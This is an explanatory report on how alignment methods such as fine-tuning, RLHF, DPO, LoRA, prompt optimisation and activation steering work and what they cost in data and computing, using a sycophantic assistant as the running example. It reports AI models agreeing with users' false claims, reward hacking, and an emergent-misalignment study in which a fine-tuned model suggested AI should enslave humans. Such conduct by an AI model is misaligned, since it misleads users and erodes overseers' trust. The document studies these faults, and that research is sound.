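# Optimisation-based methods for aligning language models, and what they cost in data and computing

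## What are these methods, and which part of the model does each change?

Optimisation-based alignment methods change how a trained language model behaves by searching for settings that score well on data. They include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO), low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and prompt optimisation. Most of them change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but prompt optimisation changes the input instead. Another technique, activation steering, adds a vector to the numbers the model computes while it runs, leaving the weights and input unchanged. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that uses no machine optimisation and works with a single pair of prompts, which raised the question of whether methods that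 need more data and computing are always necessary.

### From prompt to answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of connected processing nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight (or parameter), and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every user and every question.

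A prompt is the text that a user supplies. A program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token's embedding vector, a fixed list of numbers, and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) formally describes the answer that the user reads as the sequence of tokens this loop produces.

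Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which stacks many similar layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The numbers the layers compute for each token are called activations. The model keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next but computes new activations for each prompt.

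Every token carries a running vector through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line. If $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, then

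$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the attention part and $f_\ell$ that of the feed-forward part. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

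The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Since the layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and each output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This makes steering possible, because a vector that an engineer adds halfway up the stack reaches the later layers in the same way as the layers' own outputs.

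### What pretraining leaves undone

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model is good at predicting web pages, but it may continue a question with five more questions instead of answering it, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that established RLHF for general instructions, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

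A well-chosen prompt makes up part of the difference. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces an example where GPT-3 receives a few sentences of bad English, each with its correction, and then a new bad sentence, "The patient was died." GPT-3 continues with "The patient died." This technique, called few-shot prompting, changes nothing in the model.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning improves on prompting. They fine-tuned GPT-3 with human feedback, named the result InstructGPT, and paid contractors to compare the two models' answers to prompts from OpenAI customers whose data had not been used in training. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Measured from an even 50%, the prompt therefore closed less than half of the gap. The contractors also preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion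 weights to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. These are the judgements of a small, hired group, though contractors who had supplied no training data showed about the same preference.

That paper also defines alignment as training a model to act in accordance with the user's intention, which may be explicit, as in an instruction, or implicit, as in the expectation that answers will be truthful. Ouyang and colleagues add that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" at large. Control is narrower. Turner and colleagues use the word interchangeably with "steer", to mean changing one property of the output, such as its topic or sentiment. Here alignment means getting a model to behave as intended in general, and control means getting it to do so in one respect. A test showing that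 a method controls one behaviour very well therefore doesn't establish that the model behaves as intended in other respects.

### An assistant that agrees with false statements

One control problem serves as the example throughout. A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the assistant to confirm it. The assistant answers "Yes, that's right", although it names Canberra when asked neutrally for the capital. The aim is to make the assistant correct this user while still agreeing with users who are right and otherwise behaving as before.

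Researchers call the fault sycophancy but define it differently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the model moves towards it; and, as a result, the reply is less accurate, shows less independent reasoning or leaves out a correction that was due. This definition includes unearned praise and silence about an error. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only agreement with a claim that the model can identify as false. A model that has never learned the capital of Australia may agree with a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, so the paper's dataset keeps only facts that a model judges correctly. Each fact has two versions, in which the user asserts either the true or the false value and the assistant's reply is identical, so the two versions differ only in whether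 the claim is true. The Sydney example follows the stricter definition.

Polite wording makes sycophancy harder to grade. Under the grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a reply is not sycophantic if it opens with "I understand why you might think that" and then corrects the user. A reply that opens with "You are right" before explaining why the user is wrong is often sycophantic, because the explicit agreement misleads. Replies that change the subject fall into neither category. A method that only made the assistant evasive would therefore lower the sycophancy score without producing the correction the user needs.

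The fault is common in at least some models that have already had alignment training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and kept only those that a model answered correctly both in the original order and with the options swapped. Stated wrong opinions then changed the answer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32.8% of these questions, and pushback with no content changed it on 38.6%. The same pushback changed the answer of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 10.7% of questions and of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on 0.8%, so the severity depends heavily on the model. A question counted if any one wrong opinion changed the answer, so these rates are an upper bound on how often a single wrong opinion works. All three are small models from 2024, and the numbers do not carry over to the largest current systems.

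RLHF is both a remedy for sycophancy and a suspected cause of it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the view that it is a cause to Perez and colleagues (2022). RLHF trains models for human approval, and people sometimes approve of agreement more than of correction. If this view is right, RLHF can cause sycophancy or remove it, depending on which answers the people comparing them prefer.

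### Sorting the methods by what they change

Turner and colleagues sort earlier attempts to influence a model's output by whether they change the weights, the prompt, the token embeddings, the activations, or decoding (the step that picks a token from the computed probabilities). Decoding methods are outside the scope of this report. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use a coarser division into weights, input and activations. They compare the weights to a landscape and each answer to a path through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes where the path starts, and steering changes the activations to divert the path along the way.

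SFT, RLHF and DPO usually change all the weights. To correct the example assistant with SFT, a developer collects conversations in which a good answer corrects a false statement, and trains the model to imitate them. For RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, such as one that agrees that Sydney is the capital and one that names Canberra. A separate reward model learns from these preference pairs to score answers, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. DPO trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In all three methods, the new weights affect how the model responds to every later prompt, including those unrelated to capitals or corrections. Ostermann and colleagues recommend such weight changes when the new behaviour should be general and permanent, and note that they are hard to undo.

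LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Prompt optimisation changes no weights and searches for the input that makes the model score best. That input may be readable text, such as "Check each claim before you agree with it", or a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors that correspond to no words. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged. In its simplest form, an engineer runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property of interest, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers.

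The last column of the table concerns the backward pass. Every method needs forward passes, which compute an output from an input. A backward pass computes how each adjustable number should change to improve the score, and it requires more computation and memory than a forward pass.

| Method | What changes | Data needed | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All weights, or a chosen subset | Prompts with example answers | Yes |
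| RLHF | All weights, or a chosen subset | Preference pairs for the reward model; prompts for the answers it scores | Yes |
| DPO | All weights, or a chosen subset | Preference pairs | Yes |
| LoRA | Small added matrices; original weights frozen | Example answers or preference pairs, depending on the objective | Yes |
| Prompt optimisation: wording | The instruction text | Test prompts and a way to score the answers | In some versions |
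| Prompt optimisation: soft prompt | Vectors added to the input | Usually prompts with example answers | Yes |
| Steering: computed vector | Activations at chosen layers | Contrast pairs; one can be enough | No |
| Steering: trained vector | Activations at chosen layers | Example answers or preference pairs | Yes |

LoRA can be combined with either SFT or DPO, because it determines which numbers training can change, while they determine what the training aims at. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary weight changes, LoRA matrices and steering vectors, each once with an imitation objective and once with a preference objective.

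Xu and colleagues also show that the three kinds of change are algebraically related. Much of a transformer consists of linear steps that turn an input vector $h$ into $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ a fixed vector called the bias. A single formula covers every way of altering such a step:

$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

$m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the changes. Fine-tuning uses both $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$. LoRA uses only $\Delta W$, restricted to the product of two thin matrices, and a steering vector uses only $\Delta b$. For a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the formulas of Xu and colleagues give about 16.8 million adjustable numbers for fine-tuning, 65,536 for LoRA with matrices whose shorter side is eight (rank 8), and 4,096 for steering.

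The two changes also differ in how they depend on the prompt. The term $\Delta W\,h$ depends on $h$, so a weight change can act strongly on one prompt and hardly at all on another, whereas the steering term $\Delta b$ is the same whatever the user writes. Steering away from agreement therefore also acts on the assistant when the user has correctly said Canberra, although later layers may react differently from case to case. Experiments are needed to determine whether steering can remove false agreement and leave true agreement intact.

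The boundaries between the classes are also less firm than the table suggests. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which draws on work by Dherin and colleagues (2025), even the effect of a prompt can take the form of a small update to the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats a change to the activations as a very restricted LoRA update, and points to several newer steering methods that train their interventions on an ordinary fine-tuning objective. These methods leave the weights frozen but need a dataset and backward passes, as LoRA does. A soft prompt likewise needs a training run, whereas a handwritten prompt takes almost no data or computing to make. The data and computing a method needs therefore depend less on where it intervenes than on whether the developer calculates the change directly from a few examples or searches for it using many.

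## Why do they need training data and an optimisation run?

Fine-tuning, preference training and prompt optimisation all aim to minimise a loss, or objective, which measures how badly the system does on a set of data. The data defines what counts as doing well, and the optimisation run searches for the setting with the lowest loss.

### The common objective

In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\phi, z_i)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

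- $\phi$ is the adjustable part: all the weights, a pair of LoRA matrices, or a prompt.
- $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the $N$ items of data.
- $\ell(\phi, z_i)$ is the loss on item $i$, which falls as the model does better on that item.
- $\pi_\phi$ is the model with setting $\phi$, viewed as a rule that gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$. $\pi_0$ is the original model.
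- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's, averaged over prompts.
- $\beta \ge 0$ sets how heavily that movement counts.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula of this form for most training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y^*$ is $-\log \pi_\phi(y^* \mid x)$, which is large when the model assigns the example a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the loss on a prompt is minus the average score of the model's own answers, so a lower loss means a higher average score.

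For a single prompt, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the example assistant either agrees with the user who says Sydney, with probability 0.9, or corrects the user, with probability 0.1. The divergence is zero if training changes nothing and about 1.76, using natural logarithms, if training swaps the two probabilities. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the penalty keeps answers varied and discourages reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in ways that its designers did not intend. Without the penalty, if a scoring model happened to give higher scores to replies containing the word "actually", the assistant could learn to put it in every reply.

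Some runs, including ordinary SFT, have no penalty. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that smaller training steps, which also tend to keep a model near its starting point, improved SFT considerably. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used no penalty for reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems and $\beta = 0.001$ on harder ones. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) optimises prompt wording only for the prompt's score on a set of test questions.

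### Why the target has to come from data

Developers need data because nobody knows how to write "do not flatter" as a formula over tokens. A penalty on the words "Yes, that's right" would also punish the assistant for agreeing with a user who says Australia's capital is Canberra, and it would miss a reply that uses other words to agree with a user who says it is Sydney. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user claimed and whether the claim is true. People can judge this in a single case without being able to state a rule for all cases. Developers therefore collect judgements about many cases and use their average in place of a rule.

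These judgements take three common forms. The table shows each for the user who asks the assistant to confirm that Sydney is the capital.

| Kind of data | One item | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The user's message and a reply that someone wrote: "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." | A higher probability for each token of that reply |
| Preference pair | The message, that reply, the reply "Yes, that's right", and a label marking the correction as better | A higher probability for the correction relative to the agreement |
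| Scored rollout | The message, whatever the assistant generates in response, and a score of 1 if it corrects the user and 0 if not | A higher average score |

The exact losses for preference pairs are given alongside the methods that use them. Prompt optimisation usually relies on scores. For instance, *C-MOP* (2026) searches for the instruction that performs best on average across a set of questions with known answers.

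*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts training on examples with training on scores. Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to reproduce prepared answers, but does not always convey which answers people would find good or useful. Scores give feedback on the model's own answers. For example, an assistant trained only on examples of well-phrased corrections would get no feedback during training when its own replies were flattering.

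Data defines the target only for the situations it covers. If every user in the dataset is wrong, an assistant that always contradicts the user has a very low loss, and the objective does not favour one that checks the claim first. The example dataset therefore needs users who correctly say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and enough different subjects that memorising that fact is not sufficient for a low loss.

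### Why the setting has to come from a search

Even a perfectly defined target does not reveal which weights would produce it. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, mathematicians can write down the ideal answers exactly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the result as a theorem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the correction scores 1 and the agreement scores 0 in the example with two replies, the ideal assistant corrects the user 86% of the time when $\beta = 0.25$, but only 23% when $\beta = 1$, because the penalty then offsets most of the gain.

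This formula describes probabilities, but a developer needs weights. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ answers of 20 tokens. Even if a developer had all those probabilities, no known formula would convert them into billions of weights, because each weight affects the output through many layers and for every prompt. Some interventions avoid this problem, such as a computed steering vector, which comes directly from a subtraction. The other methods start from the existing setting and improve it in small steps.

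When the adjustable part consists of numbers, the standard procedure is gradient descent. One step of SFT goes as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the model reads a small batch of examples and computes a probability for each token of the example replies. The training program turns these probabilities into an average loss $L$.
2. In the backward pass, the program works from the last layer to the first and uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, $\nabla L$.
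3. The program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) has the same rule with a plus sign, because it maximises a reward.

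The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with a single weight $b$, where the probability of a correction is $p = 1/(1+e^{-b})$. At $b = -2.20$, $p$ is 0.10 and the loss, $-\log p$, is 2.30. The slope of the loss is $-(1-p) = -0.90$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the weight by 0.45 to $-1.75$. The probability of a correction rises to 0.15 and the loss falls to 1.91. A second step raises the probability to 0.21. Training a real model takes many small steps because a single large jump would be risky, since the slopes describe the loss only near the current weights and each batch is only a sample of the data. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

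Scores complicate the backward pass. The model draws its tokens at random, so the chain rule cannot run from the score of a finished answer back through the draw to the weights. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity that *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets beside the SFT gradient. If $J$ is the average score, then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

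where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. The program generates answers, computes the direction that would make each one more probable, and multiplies that direction by the answer's score. With scores of 0 and 1, this is an SFT step on the answers that succeeded. In practice, programs often subtract the average score of several answers to the same prompt, so that below-average answers become less probable. An assistant that never corrects the user receives only zeros, and the step changes nothing.

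An instruction such as "Check each claim before you agree with it" can't be changed by a tiny amount, so its wording has no gradient to follow, and search methods usually test different versions and keep the best. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a general loop that starts with a few prompts, scores them, generates variations of the promising ones and returns the best prompt found. The procedure in *From Monolithic to Modular* keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current one on held-out questions. For the example assistant, a program might compare ten versions of the instruction on the same hundred conversations, keep the one that produces the most correct replies, and have a language model rewrite it. Some methods do use gradients to choose tokens, and soft prompts can be optimised by ordinary gradient descent because they consist of numbers.

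### How much one item can teach

The three kinds of data differ greatly in how much information each item carries. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expected answer carries less information than a surprising one.

*bits per sample*, an essay on learning efficiency, compares two kinds of feedback on a question whose answer is a single token. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, showing it the answer conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. Telling it only whether its own answer was right conveys at most $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average.

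| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Demonstrations have the largest advantage over scores when the model nearly always fails. An assistant that corrects the Sydney user once in a hundred attempts learns very little from most of its scores, while a single demonstration shows it what to write.

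Real answers are longer than one token, which widens the gap. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around one bit per token, so a 30-token correction carries roughly 30 bits. Memorising the text would require at most that much, and learning the general habit may take far less. A preference label carries at most one bit, because it has only two possible values, however long the two answers are, though an answer written by a person can also show the model wording it would not have produced.

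A scored rollout also carries on the order of one bit, which Thinking Machines derives from the policy-gradient step. The step multiplies a direction, which the program can compute without knowing the score, by a single number, the score relative to the average. Only that number depends on what the developer wants, so the step can carry no more information about the target than the number does. If the number can take $B$ distinguishable values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of the length of the answer or the size of the model. An answer of several thousand tokens then provides about a thousandth as much information per token as a demonstration. For tasks that take a million tokens, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the figure at less than a millionth of a bit per generated token.

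A low score also doesn't show which part of a response is wrong, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out. The assistant might agree that Sydney is the capital, or begin with "You are right" and then name Canberra. If the grader marks both responses as sycophantic, both receive 0, although the second needs only a different opening.

This argument assumes a policy-gradient method with one score at the end of each episode. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those that train a model to predict its surroundings, might extract more information from an episode. Partial credit also raises the limit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article, a model is unlikely to be able to use more than a few of them. Both articles describe their figures as upper limits, so a model may learn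 less.

The count also treats all bits as equally useful, but much of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to the developer's aim. A written correction of the Sydney claim also teaches its author's tone, length and punctuation, and as Morris and colleagues argue, SFT cannot separate the features that matter from the rest. A score carries information only about the behaviour it measures. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning can bring large gains within ten steps. The essay adds that further SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though SFT provides a loss at every token. That comparison is hard to interpret, because with scores of 0 and 1 a policy-gradient step is itself imitation of the model's successes.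 Reinforcement learning's advantage may come from making failed answers less likely, or from generating fresh answers after each update.

For Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. They then went back to the original model and had the trained one grade every token of its answers, and it reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps. Feedback on every token therefore cut the number of steps by a factor of about 7 to 10, far less than the thousandfold difference in bits. The comparison also favours the second run, because the grader had already learned the good answers through reinforcement learning.

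### What one step costs

Each step also takes computation, and a simple rule gives the amount. When a transformer processes a token, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the program adds the result to a sum. This makes 2 operations per weight per token in the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives another 4 for the backward pass: 2 to find the slope for the weight itself, and 2 to find the slopes for the incoming activations, which earlier layers need for their own calculation. The total for training is therefore 6, and EleutherAI's *transformer math* writes the cost of a run as

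$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data.

A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 16 billion operations per token to run and 48 billion to train. Fine-tuning it once on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total, takes about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Testing each of 100 instructions on 100 conversations of the same length processes as many tokens but takes about a third as many operations, because it uses only forward passes. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate each answer before it can train on it, so each generated token takes at least 8 operations per weight, not counting the computation needed to score the answer. Generating tokens is also slower than processing the same number of existing tokens, because the model produces them one at a time.

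The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model calculates that this part takes as much computation as everything else once the text has more than eight times as many tokens as the residual stream has entries. With 4,096 entries, that point is about 33,000 tokens, so the omission makes little difference for short conversations like those in the example.

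Memory use rises more steeply than computation. Training programs commonly use mixed precision, calculating with 16-bit numbers but keeping a 32-bit copy of each weight because 16-bit rounding would erase many of the small updates. They also commonly use Adam, a version of gradient descent that stores two running averages for every weight, one of its recent slopes and one of how much those slopes vary. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, added up the memory this requires, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts it the same way.

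| Stored during training | Bytes per weight | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Running the same model at 16 bits takes only the 16 GB in the first row, plus working memory for the text.

The total for training is a minimum too, because the backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates about 20 stored vectors per token in each layer. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, a common shape at 8 billion weights, that is about 5 MB per token, or 52 GB for a batch of 10,000 tokens. Storing only some activations and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes more operations. Thinking Machines estimates that fine-tuning all the weights usually takes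 about ten times as many processors as running the model.

The backward pass accounts for much of this memory. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) examined methods that estimate slopes by running the model with slightly shifted weights and comparing the losses. For a 13-billion-weight model, this lowered the memory needed with Adam from 239 GB to 151 GB, and to 74 GB when the weights were stored at 16 bits. These methods still need data and many steps, and their slope estimates are noisier than those from a backward pass.

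## How does fine-tuning on examples work, and how many does it take?

About a thousand good examples can be enough for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to change how a strong pretrained model answers. Developers trying to improve many skills at once have used close to a million. SFT can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that none of the examples mention.

### From an example to a loss

A developer first collects prompts and a good answer to each, such as the Sydney message and the answer "It's Canberra", and keeps some of these pairs out of training to use for testing.

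The model reads each prompt joined to its answer, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. If the prompt's tokens counted too, the model would also learn to write users' false claims. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the average loss per token is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the tokenizer turns the answer into "It's", "Canberra" and a token that marks the end. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

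| Answer token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Canberra | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| End of answer | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 1.57 | | 0.42 |

The probability of the whole answer, the product of the three token probabilities, rises from 0.9% to 28.5%. The first update pushes hardest on "Canberra", because the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score (its value before the softmax) is $-(1-p)/T$, which is $-0.32$ for "Canberra" and only $-0.03$ for the end marker.

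The program calculates the 0.05 for "Canberra" as if the answer had already begun with "It's", even if the model would normally have begun with "Yes". Because the program supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, one forward pass gives all three losses. But the model gets no practice in recovering from its own bad starts.

One pass through the training set is an epoch, and after several epochs the model may start to memorise the examples' wording, which is called overfitting. Developers usually watch the loss on the held-out items and stop when it begins to rise, but the loss can rise while the model's answers improve. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs, or about 470 updates. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out text rose, yet ChatGPT gave its answers better grades. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average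 loss. In the table, it is 4.8 before training and 1.5 after.) The team therefore picked a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

### What a thousand examples can do

LIMA is the classic evidence that a small set of examples can be enough. It was made by fine-tuning LLaMa, a pretrained Meta model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's as equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4, whose answers they preferred in the other 57%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of a dataset called Alpaca.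 The models LIMA was compared with date from April 2023.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on increasing numbers of Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers on a six-point scale. The grades stayed flat even with 16 times as many examples. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the grade by half a point, and more varied prompts also helped.

The paper explains this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment shows it which format to use when talking to users. This fits well with the result that adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%, since 30 examples are too few to teach conversation from nothing. A small number of examples worked less well for safety. The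 set contained 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for reasoning in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning that Google's Gemini had generated. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when they also made the model continue if it was about to stop too soon while answering.

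Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. However, to select the 1,000, the team first generated reasoning for all 59,000 questions and used two models to discard the ones that were too easy. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave only 36.7%.

A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen set correct. The fine-tuned model improved despite so many wrong answers, which suggests that it was learning to reason at length. Muennighoff and colleagues propose that the fine-tuning "just activates" an ability from pretraining, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and their starting model had already been trained to follow instructions.

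### Why other datasets are much larger

A small set of examples can't give a model much new information. LIMA's answers contain about 685,000 tokens. At the earlier figure of roughly one bit per token, that is less than 90 kilobytes of information, much of it about style, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens. A modest number of corrections may be enough to teach the example assistant to use what it already knows about the world's capitals when a user is wrong, but the examples must also contain any capitals it doesn't know.

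Developers who want a broad assistant therefore combine many datasets. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 939,344 prompts for SFT:

| Purpose | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Programming | 142,275 | 15% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Recall of knowledge | 104,982 | 11% |
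| Other languages | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instructions, such as "exactly three paragraphs" | 29,980 | 3% |

Fine-tuning datasets built for one purpose can also be large. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) describes MathInstruct, which has 262,000 mathematics problems, and UltraChat, which has 774,000 conversations.

Developers chose these amounts, and a smaller selection might have worked as well. For reasoning, how much a larger dataset helps depends on the test. A DeepSeek model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for s1, but on MATH500, an easier set of problems, the two scored 94.3% and 93.0%. Even after SFT on the Tülu mix, further training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers raised the 70-billion-weight model's average score from 72.6 to 76.2.

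Training the assistant to stop endorsing false claims is closer to LIMA's case than to Tülu's, because it requires one new habit. These results suggest that hundreds or a few thousand varied conversations could be enough, if some include users whose claims are true. The results don't show that the habit would stay limited to its intended subject.

### When narrow examples change other behaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and gave no warning. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For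 example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

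*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect. The second control used almost the same code as the training that did, so the effect must depend partly on the context in which the assistant wrote the code, not only on the code's flaws.

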